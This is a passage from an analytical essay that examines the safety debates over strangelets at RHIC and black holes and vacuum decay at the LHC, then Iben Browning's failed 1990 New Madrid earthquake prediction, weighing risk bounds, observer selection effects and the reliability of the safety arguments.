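This argument assumes that a strangelet would last the millions of years it takes a star to form. If it lasted only a second, it would decay harmlessly in space but could still come to rest near RHIC and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues accepted this objection and thanked Wagner and Kent for correspondence about it. Kent added others, including that a strangelet might turn into something harmless when it absorbed hydrogen, which makes up most of the gas in space, but keep growing when it absorbed the heavier nuclei found on Earth.

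The two arguments have different weaknesses, so a real danger would go undetected only if both failed. A short-lived strangelet would still have had time to destroy the Moon, and the supernova argument already assumes that strangelets form only at rest. Even so, Jaffe and colleagues conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", and said they relied mainly on theory.

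### Bounds, estimates and 120 deaths

All these figures are risk bounds, or upper limits on a probability, and are easily mistaken for estimates of the probability itself. Dar and colleagues, for example, calculated that if RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth were much higher than 2 in 100 million, astronomers should have seen more supernovae. The real chance could be far lower, and Kent noted that if current theory is correct it is exactly zero. A bound also depends on how much evidence is available. If the Moon's soil had ten times as much iron, the first limit in the table would be ten times lower, even though the risk from RHIC would be the same.

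Kent's complaint was that physicists had presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance in themselves. He proposed a test: would people go ahead if they knew that the risk was as high as the bound allowed? With a world population of six billion, the supernova bound gives:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that if a government would refuse an experiment certain to kill 120 people, it should also refuse one with a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, since people normally regard a gamble with lives as at least as bad as the certain loss of the same average number. He was not predicting that RHIC would kill 120 people. By the same calculation, the committee's weakest lunar bound, 1 in 100,000, corresponds to an average of 60,000 deaths. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent's calculation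 is nevertheless a fair answer to anyone who offers the bound alone as proof of safety. It is much weaker against the theoretical arguments, which he deliberately left aside.

The first version of the committee's review, in 1999, had offered the bounds in this way. Its lunar limits were about ten times weaker than the later ones, and the weakest was 1 in 10,000. According to Kent, the committee wrote that this still left "a comfortable margin of error".

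Years later he guessed that they had been reassured by working out what would have happened to the Moon if RHIC were certain to cause a disaster. In that case, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets there, and the Moon's survival would be practically impossible. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence against a risk of that size, although it is overwhelming evidence against certain disaster.

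Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk was 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years and so doesn't rule out a catastrophe in that time.

Kent also proposed his own limit, based on British rules for nuclear waste instead of Compton's three in a million. The rules capped the risk of an accident that might kill about five people at one in a million per year. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be a billion times stricter, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He put the limit at 10⁻²² if people not yet born also count. The supernova bound is about two million times the 10⁻¹⁵ limit.

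Kent acknowledged that others would choose differently. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed comparing RHIC's risk with the risk that an asteroid wipes out humanity, which he put at between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. He objected that an unavoidable natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. He was less decisive about benefits, since physics might produce a discovery that saves many lives, and even a small chance of this could outweigh a risk near 10⁻¹⁵. His figure is therefore better as a test of consistency than as a limit that every experiment must meet.

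The committee revised its review after Kent's criticism. In the second version, it tightened the lunar limits, dropped the claim about a comfortable margin, and stated that it did not "attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". It also admitted that the evidence from space could fail under sufficiently unfavorable assumptions.

### The problem of lucky observers

The evidence from space had another problem, which neither group had addressed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed and corrected the problem. They also count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far higher than the 2 in 100 million that the argument produced.

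Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival can't show that such disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The same observation selection effect complicates the record of extinction predictions.

They repaired the argument by using objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into strange matter or a black hole, and astronomers have seen planets around other stars and many stars more than ten billion years old. A collapse of the vacuum would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming, and for this case they used the Earth's age instead. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than most habitable planets. If disasters had frequently sterilised space, most observers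 should live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years at any given place. They took from the Brookhaven review the estimate that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to cause one, which made the annual risk from accelerators less than one in a trillion.

Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that if a disaster can strike a planet only after it forms, young and old planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about the risk. He also thought the factor of a thousand was too generous, because under the committee's most cautious assumptions it would be only ten. The figure of 10⁻¹² is also a thousand times his own limit.

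Kent's first point seems right for strangelets, which wouldn't remain for billions of years in a place where a planet would later form. But observations of other planets and old stars don't depend on when the Earth formed. The selection problem also largely doesn't affect the original supernova argument, because people on Earth would survive stars exploding in distant galaxies and could count the explosions. The Moon is weaker evidence, since anything violent enough to convert it might also have killed everyone on Earth.

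### What RHIC found

RHIC began colliding nuclei in the summer of 2000, and physicists looked for strangelets among the debris. In *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*, Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues used STAR, one of the collider's large detectors, to search 61 million central gold collisions from 2004, the 4 per cent in which the nuclei met most nearly head-on. A strangelet has little charge for its mass, so magnets would barely bend its path, and it would hit an instrument 18 metres along the beam line. Neutrons hit the instrument too, but they arrive spread out, while a strangelet would deposit a large amount of energy in one narrow shower. The team found no such shower. For strangelets heavier than about 30 protons, they set upper limits ranging from a few per million central collisions to a few per ten million.

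An earlier search at the AGS was more sensitive to negatively charged strangelets, the dangerous kind. Van Buren's *Negatively Charged Strangelet Search using the E864 Spectrometer at the AGS* reported none in about 14 billion central collisions.

These searches could not by themselves establish that the collider was safe. RHIC's original ten-year plan included about eight billion collisions as central as those in the STAR sample. If one in ten million had made a strangelet, the collider would have produced about 800, and a single dangerous one would have been enough to cause the feared catastrophe.

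RHIC made its last collisions, between oxygen nuclei, on 6 February 2026. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026) and CERN Courier's *Final collisions for the RHIC* (2026) both report that its newest detector recorded 40 billion snapshots of gold collisions in the final run alone. The Earth's survival adds little to the case for safety. If each snapshot counts as one collision, survival suggests a risk of no more than about 1 in 40 billion per collision, and the supernova limit was already 250 million times lower. Survival is also subject to the selection effect, and it can't rule out a strangelet that is still growing very slowly.

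The measurements from these collisions are much better evidence. Physicists at CERN reviewed the early results while preparing for a larger collider. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reports that the proportions of particles made at RHIC closely matched those expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, even for rare particles with three strange quarks. Theorists knew of one process that might favour strangelets at high energies, in which a hot drop of quarks cools slowly and sheds strange antiquarks, leaving strange quarks behind. This would need a long-lived drop with many more quarks than antiquarks, but RHIC's drops flew apart within 10⁻²³ seconds and had only a small surplus of quarks.

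RHIC also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same furnace model described the results. This supported the committee's use of iron in place of gold in its argument about the Moon. The measured spread of particle speeds was at least as wide as the committee had assumed for strangelets, which made strangelets less likely to form only at rest.

Strange matter may still exist, perhaps inside neutron stars. But the alarm was unfounded, because it also required a collider to make negative strangelets, and the evidence against that was strong in 1999 and is stronger now.

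The first safety review reached the right conclusion about the physics, and its theoretical arguments have held up well. Its treatment of risk was unsound, because the committee called a 1 in 10,000 bound comfortable and overlooked ways the evidence from space could fail. Outside criticism led the committee to correct much of this within a year or so. However, Kent understood that the government had approved the experiments based partly on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again with the revised one. In April 2003, almost three years after the first collisions, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original.

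## Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Wagner wrote about black holes in his 1999 letter on Brookhaven, but the debate soon shifted to strangelets. Concern about black holes returned with the LHC, which CERN designed to collide protons at a combined energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), seven times the energy of its nearest rival. In their 2008 safety review, Ellis and colleagues compared this to the energy of two colliding mosquitoes. They added that under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC could not make a black hole, because gravity between single particles is far too weak.

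According to some newer theories, the LHC could make black holes. In these theories, space has extra dimensions, too small for anyone to have noticed, and gravity spreads into them at short distances. Gravity normally becomes four times as strong when two particles move twice as close together. With two extra dimensions it would become 16 times as strong, and with three, 32 times. Gravity might then be as strong as the other forces at around 1 TeV, instead of at about ten thousand trillion TeV, and two colliding particles could form a black hole much smaller than a proton.

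Physicists expected any black hole made at the LHC to vanish at once. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass, and that smaller ones are hotter and radiate faster. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) puts the lifetime of one made at the LHC at about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has detected Hawking radiation, but physicists also have a more general reason to expect decay. In quantum mechanics, an object breaks up into lighter particles unless a conservation law forbids it, and no known law forbids this for a black hole made from ordinary quarks and gluons.

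### Doubts about evaporation

CERN's 2003 safety review relied on Hawking radiation to rule out danger from black holes. The next year, William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes radiate was still an open question. Wagner used their paper against CERN, as Johnson (2009) describes in *The Black Hole Case*, a legal study of the dispute. Unruh told the *New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, and that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

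Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen, a pioneer of chaos theory who had trained in immunology, calculated that a stable black hole might destroy the Earth slightly more than five years after the LHC's first collisions at full energy. Two journals rejected his work, and he admitted that the argument came from people "almost devoid of credentials in the field". CERN did not reply to him formally but arranged for Hermann Nicolai, of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to comment. Nicolai found the argument invalid and internally inconsistent.

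### What a stable black hole would do

Giddings, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had written a paper about the LHC as a black hole factory, and it drew many worried questions. In 2007 he began a long study of the danger with Mangano, who worked at CERN. They assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking was wrong and black holes last forever, and asked whether the cosmic-ray argument would still show that the LHC was safe.

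The simple form of the cosmic-ray argument would not hold for black holes, because of the same difference in speed that had complicated the argument about strangelets and the Moon. A 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray would carry at least 100,000 TeV of energy and travel at very nearly the speed of light. Most black holes made in the LHC's head-on collisions would also exceed Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres a second, but a few might be slow enough to stay.

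Most of these black holes would start out electrically charged, because quarks are, and matter slows charged particles. The Earth would stop singly charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Both have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, so charged black holes must be harmless. But a neutral black hole would interact only through gravity, and would hit roughly one particle while crossing the whole Earth. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore no evidence that stable, neutral black holes are harmless.

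It would be odd for a black hole to be electrically neutral and yet never evaporate. It would have to lose its charge by pulling particles out of the vacuum around it, a process that depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, which would make it evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes shed their charge but do not evaporate. They considered the possibility anyway because nobody could strictly rule it out.

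They next calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow, choosing the assumption that gave faster growth wherever they were unsure. At first the black hole would be too small to attract much, and would have to pull each nucleus away from the electric forces holding it in place. Once its pull reached beyond the width of an atom, matter would flow in from all sides like a fluid.

The growth time depends mainly on the crossover radius, the distance beyond which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If the crossover radius is smaller than an atom, the extra dimensions stop strengthening the black hole's pull very early in its growth. By the time that pull reached across an atom, the black hole would weigh about 100,000 tonnes, and doubling that weight would take around 100 billion years. With fewer extra dimensions, the crossover radius can be larger and growth is faster. The table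 counts time as a dimension, so ordinary spacetime has four.

| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Dense star used as a check | How long such a star could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300,000 years | White dwarf | A few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarf | A few thousand years |
| 7 | 6 billion years | White dwarf | At most about 80 million years |
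| 8 to 11 | About 100 billion years | Neutron star | About 10 million years |

The Sun has about five billion years left, and only with five or six dimensions might a black hole grow fast enough to threaten the Earth in that time. For these cases, physicists assessing the risk looked for an object dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. They chose white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. Along its diameter, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun contains nearly 19 times the material needed to stop the heaviest LHC black hole in five dimensions, and twice the amount needed in six.

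Strong magnetic fields could spoil the comparison by draining energy from cosmic rays before they reach the star. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for heavy white dwarfs with weak fields, and listed eight that have survived for about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. The composition of cosmic rays is uncertain, but they calculated that even if all were iron nuclei, which make fewer black holes than protons do, a suitable white dwarf should have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

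If the crossover radius is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to harm the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed the white dwarfs. These ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible radius. Like the supernova argument about strangelets, this argument largely avoids the observation selection effect because it relies on distant stars.

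Neutron stars are denser still and would stop any of these black holes, but their strong magnetic fields keep most cosmic rays from arriving with enough energy to make them. Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit an ordinary companion. Cosmic rays could make neutral black holes in the companion, and some would fly into the neutron star unhindered by its field. The argument works only if enough of the highest-energy cosmic rays are light nuclei, or if cosmic neutrinos also make black holes, so it is better as supporting evidence than as proof.

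### Plaga's objection

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who had gone to work for the German government, published the most serious criticism of the study seven weeks later. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) praised the study and used its equations, but argued that some risk remained.

He borrowed a model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which small black holes radiate much more weakly than Hawking predicted, so one could last for seconds and grow. In his example, the black hole reaches about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. By then its radiation pushes the surrounding matter back so hard that it stops growing, and it converts everything that falls in into energy at a rate of 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. This is about a third of the power that the Earth receives from the Sun, or the energy of a 12-megaton bomb every second.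 A white dwarf already gives off about 10,000 times more heat than such a black hole would add, so astronomers would see nothing unusual, and the survival of white dwarfs would not show that these black holes are safe.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied within three weeks, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, that Plaga had overestimated the black hole's power output by a factor of 10²³. In Hawking's theory the output depends on the radius, and at the radius Plaga assumed, a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, it is about a ten-millionth of a watt. Plaga's premise was that black holes radiate less than Hawking predicted, so his figure should have been lower still. They traced the error to his use of a formula that gives the output in terms of mass and holds only in ordinary space, where a one-kilogram black hole would be vastly smaller and hotter.

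Plaga responded in a later version of his paper that he had taken his formula from Casadio and Harms and had used the ordinary formula only to set its scale. This explains the source of the number but not why such a large black hole would be so bright, so the objection seems to stand. Casadio and Harms, with a colleague, also concluded in 2009 that black holes in their model would not grow catastrophically. Plaga objected that they had reached this result by leaving out sizes of the extra dimension that experiments still allowed.

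The reply did not address another of Plaga's arguments. The white dwarf calculation covers only black holes whose mass is at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because theory is unreliable below that. Plaga argued that lighter ones might interact less with matter and pass through a white dwarf. In six dimensions, he pointed out, a weakening of less than tenfold would be enough. This gap in the calculation is real, but it matters only if extra dimensions exist at the right scale and black holes don't evaporate but still lose their charge. Plaga offered no evidence that light black holes interact so weakly.

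### From "no significant risk" to "no possibility"

CERN's 2008 safety review relied on the Giddings and Mangano study for its case on stable black holes. According to Johnson, all five reviewers, including Mangano, worked in CERN's theory division. The wording became stronger at each step, although the physics had not changed. The original study found no risk "of any significance", the review found "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then wrote that the evidence excluded any possibility of danger.

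Johnson also criticises the review for offering the Earth's survival as reassurance. Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays had already subjected the Earth to the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, but this is irrelevant to neutral black holes. His criticism is a little harsh, though, because in their chapter on black holes they explain the difference in speed and then discuss white dwarfs. They also still cite Hawking radiation as a reason for safety, so the white dwarf evidence supplemented the earlier case.

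### The lawsuits

No court decided whether the LHC was safe. Wagner and Sancho had sued under an American law that requires an environmental study before any major federal action. In September 2008 the judge in Hawaii held that the law did not apply because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the collider and did not control it. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010 on different grounds, holding that speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue and that an American environmental study could not have prevented the harm.

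European critics also failed in court. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request from a group that included Rössler. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint that the German government should act against the experiments. It held that a complainant who warns of the Earth's destruction must still explain coherently how the experiment could cause it, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by imagining a terrible enough result.

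CERN itself has legal immunity in its host countries, which makes suing it directly very difficult. Johnson still thought judges should prepare for such cases, because one involving another technology might come before a court with the power to act. A judge deciding on an injunction usually weighs the likely harm on each side. If one side alleges that the world could end, almost any probability above zero seems to favor granting the injunction. Expert witnesses don't easily solve the problem, because nearly everyone who understands the physics either depends on it for a career or fears for their life.

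Johnson proposed that a judge examine how the experts reached their conclusion instead of redoing the physics. The judge could ask whether the underlying theory might be defective and whether the scientists might have made mistakes, been credulous or neglectful, or been affected by bias or outside influence. In the LHC's case, the relevant evidence includes a safety case that changed after 2003 and a review written by the laboratory's own staff.

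A court can reasonably answer these questions, but they concern the reliability of the reassurance, and a badly conducted review doesn't make a harmless machine dangerous. Critics could also raise most of them against any specialised field, because the people who understand it usually work in it. It seems sensible to apply the German court's requirement first and ask Johnson's questions only about alarms that meet it.

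### When the safety argument may be flawed

Ord and colleagues made a similar point with probabilities, using the LHC as their test case. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true, and this is all that a safety report can supply. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total is:

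0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The reader's estimate of the risk should therefore be about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed, so the estimate would be practically the same if the reported figure had been one in a trillion.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that estimated journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

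They calculated that if people would tolerate an average of 1,000 deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the 2008 review should not be treated as conclusive.

The formula gives good reason to distrust a very small probability that depends on a single chain of reasoning. It also shows why independent arguments are valuable, since a mistake in one need not affect another. Ord and colleagues praised the LHC study for offering separate reasons to think that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would stay charged, and that dense stars would have revealed any dangerous ones. The first two are not fully independent, because they rest on similar quantum principles, but this connection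 is reassuring. If those principles failed and black holes did not evaporate, the black holes would probably also keep their charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would then show that they were harmless.

Both figures of 1 in 1,000 were made up for illustration, so the formula does not show that the LHC had a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues conceded that people have very little idea what the chance of disaster would be if the argument failed. It could be much lower than 1 in 1,000, since a mistake about white dwarfs, for example, would not create extra dimensions or stop black holes from evaporating. The method can also make almost anything look dangerous if people choose the numbers carelessly. Even dropping a pencil has some conceivable chance of ending the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do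 so, and the two chances cancel out. That answer works for pencils, but a collider's critics can at least describe a mechanism for disaster, so their case still depends on evidence about that mechanism.

### Vacuum decay

Some people also feared that a collider might destroy the vacuum. In physics, the vacuum is the low-energy state that the fields filling space have settled into, but a lower one may exist. If so, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of the lower state, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

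Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered this fear in 1983 with the cosmic-ray argument, which Ord and colleagues say had not been used before. Cosmic rays have collided at far higher energies than any accelerator can reach, and no bubble has consumed the visible universe. The gap in the black hole argument doesn't arise here, because a bubble would expand wherever it formed, without having to slow down. But the observation selection effect does apply, so Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the Earth's age for this case.

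*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey to which 20 of 105 invited physicists replied. On average, they gave a 45.6 per cent chance that a lower-energy state exists, which would allow the present vacuum to decay. Assuming it can decay, they gave an average 18.8 per cent chance that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could trigger the decay.

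Opinions varied widely around these averages. On the first question, six people chose 50 per cent, often because they thought the answer unknowable, while the others mostly gave either a high or a very low figure. On the second, 11 answered zero and five gave 90 per cent or more. Those five were imagining a civilisation that could do anything the laws of physics permit, perhaps with a particle accelerator as large as the Sun. Stone and colleagues state that the survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned machines. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared journalists would suggest otherwise.

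### What the LHC found

An electrical fault stopped the LHC nine days after its first beams circulated in September 2008, and it did not collide protons until November 2009. Plaga had recommended raising the energy in modest steps and checking for danger before each increase. Technical problems led CERN to follow a similar schedule. Collisions reached 7 TeV in 2010, 8 TeV in 2012, 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022. Before the long shutdown that CERN planned for mid-2026, more than 10¹⁶ collisions had taken place in each of the two largest detectors.

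Physicists searched the debris for evaporating black holes, which should burst into many energetic particles at once, and found none. By 2018 the team running CMS, one of those detectors, had ruled out black holes of up to about 10 TeV in some of the commonly used models. A stable, neutral black hole would have escaped this search, because it would leave the detector without producing such a burst. But the results count against the idea that the LHC can make black holes at all. Before the collider started, Plaga had quoted a prediction that it would make up to one a second.

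The Earth's survival is evidence against some versions of the alarm. Plaga's example would have caused an explosion within a fraction of a second, and Rössler's five-year period has passed twice since collisions came close to full energy in 2015. But the Earth's survival is almost no evidence against a black hole that would need tens of thousands of years to grow. The best evidence against that is the survival of white dwarfs, which, together with the theoretical case for evaporation, makes the alarm unfounded. The critics were right, though, that CERN's 2003 review had relied too heavily on evaporation, which nobody had observed, and their questions helped to produce the much stronger argument of 2008.

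## The New Madrid earthquake predicted for December 1990

In February 1988, Iben Browning told a business seminar in Atlanta that a damaging earthquake could strike near Memphis in early December 1990. Newspapers began to repeat the claim in late 1989, and it came to centre on New Madrid, a Missouri town of about 3,300 people. Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) reconstructed what followed in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, a report for the US Geological Survey (USGS).

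Browning was a business consultant who lived near Albuquerque. He had a doctorate in zoology, held dozens of patents, advised clients of the brokerage firm PaineWebber on climate, and sold a newsletter for $225 a year. He had no training in seismology and never submitted his prediction to seismologists. He forecast much besides earthquakes. In a December 1989 talk, he also gave at least even odds that the U.S. federal government would fall in 1992.

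Browning never set the prediction out formally, so the expert panel that eventually reviewed it had to piece it together from his talks and interviews. He gave a 50 per cent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 in the New Madrid region on 2 or 3 December, plus or minus two days, and roughly similar odds for Tokyo and for the Hayward fault near San Francisco.

### The tidal trigger

The Moon and Sun pull on solid rock as well as on the sea. Their combined pull is greatest at new and full moon, when both line up with the Earth, and it increases further if the Moon is unusually close. In early December 1990, a full moon, the Moon's closest approach and its most northerly position all fell within three days. Browning used an astronomer's program to find the latitudes where the tidal force would peak, then searched the scientific literature for faults there that might be ready to slip.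 He compared the tide to a finger on the trigger of a gun, which would fire only if it was loaded.

Browning chose New Madrid partly because three great earthquakes had struck the area in the winter of 1811–12. He believed that the tides followed a 179-year cycle, and 1990 was 179 years after 1811.

Scientists took seriously the general idea that tides can trigger earthquakes. Over a few hours, tides change the stress on a fault far more than the slow movement of the Earth's plates does. If a fault broke as soon as the stress reached a fixed limit, tides should often determine when it broke. Researchers had looked for such a link since the nineteenth century, and some thought they had found one, but several of the positive results did not hold up on new data and one came from a mathematical error. A 1989 study of earthquakes worldwide found at most a weak effect, which would require only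 one earthquake in 80 to follow the fortnightly tidal cycle.

Even if tidal forces could trigger earthquakes, that would not have been a reason to expect one on 3 December in particular. The panel calculated that the peak stress at New Madrid would be about 0.3 millibars higher than in January 1988, a smaller change than passing weather often causes. The tidal force would also be within 1 per cent of the peaks in December 1964 and December 1982, neither of which had brought a significant earthquake.

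The 179-year cycle did not fit the earthquakes of the 1810s either. When the panel applied Browning's method to that decade, the peak corresponding to December 1990 came at the end of 1813, nearly two years after the earthquakes it was supposed to have triggered. Seismologists at Memphis State University pointed out that two of the three great earthquakes had struck when the tidal force was near a low point.

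### The odds

The long-run rate of earthquakes gives another check on Browning's figure. The Memphis seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the New Madrid zone in any two days at about 1 in 60,000. That corresponds to one every 330 years or so:

60,000 × 2 days ÷ 365 ≈ 330 years

Browning's full window, from 1 to 5 December, lasted five days. The chance of such an earthquake in any five days is therefore:

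5 ÷ (330 × 365) ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 24,000

Browning said 1 in 2, which is 12,000 times higher. This comparison is slightly unfair to him, because his range began at magnitude 6.5 and smaller earthquakes are more common. A much more generous version counts everything from magnitude 6 upwards and uses the top of the range the panel cited, a 63 per cent chance in 15 years. An average of one earthquake every 15 years would give that figure, and the chance in five days is then:

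5 ÷ (15 × 365) ≈ 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100

Browning's probability is still about 550 times too high. To justify it, he would have needed strong evidence that a tiny increase in tidal stress makes an earthquake several hundred times more likely.

### The claimed successes

Most people heard about Iben Browning's record. According to Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”*, a Memphis newspaper introduced him in November 1989 as a scientist who had correctly predicted the previous month's San Francisco earthquake, known as Loma Prieta, which killed more than 60 people.

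Browning spoke in San Francisco a week before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, and two executives who were there later vouched that he had predicted it. But a transcript shows that he said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world, and perhaps a volcano or two, around that time. He did not mention California. The world has about 110 earthquakes of that size a year, almost one every three days, so his forecast was almost certain to come true.

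He also claimed to have predicted the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens. He had told an audience in Portland, Oregon, that it was likely within about a week, and it came six days later. By then the volcano had been erupting on and off since March, its side was bulging by two metres a day, and geologists were warning in the local newspapers of a major eruption. The panel found no evidence that he had made specific forecasts beforehand for three other claimed successes: earthquakes in California in 1971 and Nicaragua in 1972, and a Colombian eruption in 1985.

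A better test was available. In December 1985 Browning had handed out a list of 35 "dates of geological danger" running to 1993. The panel counted the earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more that fell within three days of a listed date, and the volcanic eruptions that began within two days of one. It then worked out how many to expect by chance. For example, the danger periods covered 112 of the 1,732 days from January 1986 to September 1990, and the world had 164 large earthquakes in that time:

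164 × 112 ÷ 1,732 ≈ 10.6

| Events | Total | Expected near danger dates by chance | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large earthquakes worldwide, 1986–1990 | 164 | 10.6 | 12 |
| Large earthquakes between 30 and 60 degrees north or south, 1985–1990 | 55 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Volcanic eruptions, 1985–1989 | 146 | 7.9 | 4 |

Browning's dates did no better than random ones.

### Months of near-silence

The panel wrote its report in less than two weeks but did not publish it until 18 October 1990, about six weeks before the predicted earthquake. A consortium of state emergency agencies had asked for an evaluation in May. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the USGS, at first declined because it considered the prediction scientifically insignificant. It had treated most of the 300 or so predictions it had received since 1977 the same way. The USGS requested a full review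 only on 20 September.

Many seismologists likewise did not want to dignify the prediction with a reply and hoped it would go away. But Robert Herrmann of Saint Louis University called it "alarmist and irresponsible" in a local newspaper in January, and others wrote to officials in July. Spence and colleagues, who include Herrmann, still concede that seismologists explained themselves poorly to the press.

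David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University and had previously run the emergency consortium, was much more forthcoming. Spence and colleagues describe him as the only suitably qualified person who supported considering the prediction. After visiting Browning, he wrote a 13-page memo in June in which he called the method promising. He argued that Browning had at best a 1 in 2,500 chance of getting the San Francisco earthquake right by luck, but Browning had not named the place, which makes those odds less impressive.

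In July the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* ran a story based on the memo under the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", and newspapers across the region repeated it. Stewart said he was only asking people to examine the prediction, not endorsing it, but reporters could now present the matter as a disagreement between scientists. Two newspapers revealed only on 21 October that in 1976 he had promoted a psychic's prediction of a magnitude 8 earthquake in North Carolina.

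Some emergency officials dismissed the prediction, but others saw a chance to get people to prepare. One Missouri safety director said that Browning was doing a great service even if he was wrong. Agencies, shops and churches handed out hundreds of thousands of leaflets on surviving an earthquake, and only Memphis State systematically included a rebuttal of the prediction. On 26 September, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake shook the area and seemed to confirm the prediction, although the region had felt nearly 20 earthquakes of about that size since 1900.

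Afterwards many seismologists blamed journalists. One quoted in Martello's *Seismologists Grumble About `Quack' Quake Predictions* said they were "very angry with the news media". Spence and colleagues also blame their own profession and think prompt, repeated rebuttals would have helped. Their main evidence is that people seemed calmer around Memphis, where the university had campaigned against the prediction. They admit this impression is subjective, and one of them, Arch Johnston, ran the university's earthquake centre. Memphis was not especially calm either, since its Peabody Hotel, usually full in the holiday season, was about 15 per cent occupied.

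LibreTexts' *A Mix of Science and Astrology* suggests the opposite, that the panel inadvertently built up the story by rejecting the prediction. More schools announced closures after the panel reported, but by then the story had been growing for months and many districts had practical reasons to close. The failure of a late rebuttal is therefore weak evidence that an early one would have failed. Herrmann's comment in January does suggest that a single early rebuttal was not enough. The stronger argument for speaking sooner is that it would have taken so little work. The panel could have tested the tides and the list of danger dates in May, before Stewart had written his memo.

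### What happened on 3 December

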